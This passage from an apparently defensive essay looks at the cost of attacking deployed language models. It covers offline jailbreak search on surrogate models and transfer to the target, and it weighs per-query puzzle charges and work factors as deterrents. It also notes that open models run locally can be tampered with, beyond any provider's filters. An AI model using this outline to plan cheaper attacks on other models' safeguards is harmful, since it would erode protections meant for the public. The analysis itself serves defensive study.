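Offline search would get cheaper even if transfer never improved. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games.

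If the cost of surrogate attempts followed that trend, the $20 offline search would cost $1.54 after one year and 12 cents after two. With 1% transfer and a fixed charge of 3 cents, the attacker's total cost would fall from $23 to $4.54 and then to $3.12. The defender's charges would rise from 13% to 96% of that total, but only because the offline search would cost less. An attacker could also keep spending $20 and, after one year, make 13 times as many offline attempts, which might produce prompts that transfer better.

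Thirteenfold a year may be too fast for this purpose. Costs fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but Roodman and Bye find that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. A surrogate need not be a recent model, and at the slower rate the $20 search would cost $4.26 a year later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the overall decline at five- to tenfold a year. Benchmark scores are also only a rough guide to how useful a model is as a surrogate.

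Cheaper chips have contributed little to the recent decline. Renting an H100 cost $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023, $2.79 in July 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026, according to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The cloud company Nebius then raised its H100 rate from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on October 1, 2026, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. Surrogate attempts of a given quality can still get cheaper, because smaller models can now do what only larger ones could before.

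Better models don't make puzzles cheaper to solve, since solving one takes only ordinary computing. Nebius also raised its prices for that computing, by 25% for processor time and about 41% for memory. At the new rates, solving 10,000 ten-second puzzles that each use one virtual core and 2 GiB of memory costs 67 cents, up from 51 cents. For now, the cost of solving a fixed puzzle isn't falling, while the search it is meant to discourage is getting cheaper.

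Over longer periods computing does get cheaper, though much more slowly than AI. Roodman and Bye estimate that AI prices fall six times as fast as computing prices, which implies that the price of computing falls by a factor of about 1.5 each year. An operator would have to raise bcrypt's cost setting by one about every 19 months to keep the price of a guess constant. Logins need not take longer, because the operator can buy faster servers as the attacker buys faster guessing machines.

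A model provider could make its puzzles harder on the same schedule. The new difficulty would apply to every later query, whereas a stolen password hash keeps its old work factor. But harder puzzles don't make searching on surrogates more expensive. If the cost of surrogate search fell 13-fold in a year, the provider would have to raise its charge from 3 cents to about 21 cents per query to keep the total in the example at $23. Honest customers would then pay seven times as much per query, even though only the attacker had saved money.

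Eventually an attacker may not need the target model at all. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Someone who runs such a model can interfere directly with how it produces its answers, as Timm and colleagues point out, and no provider's filters apply. Once an open model can give a dangerous answer as well as the deployed model does, a work factor on the deployed model no longer protects that answer.
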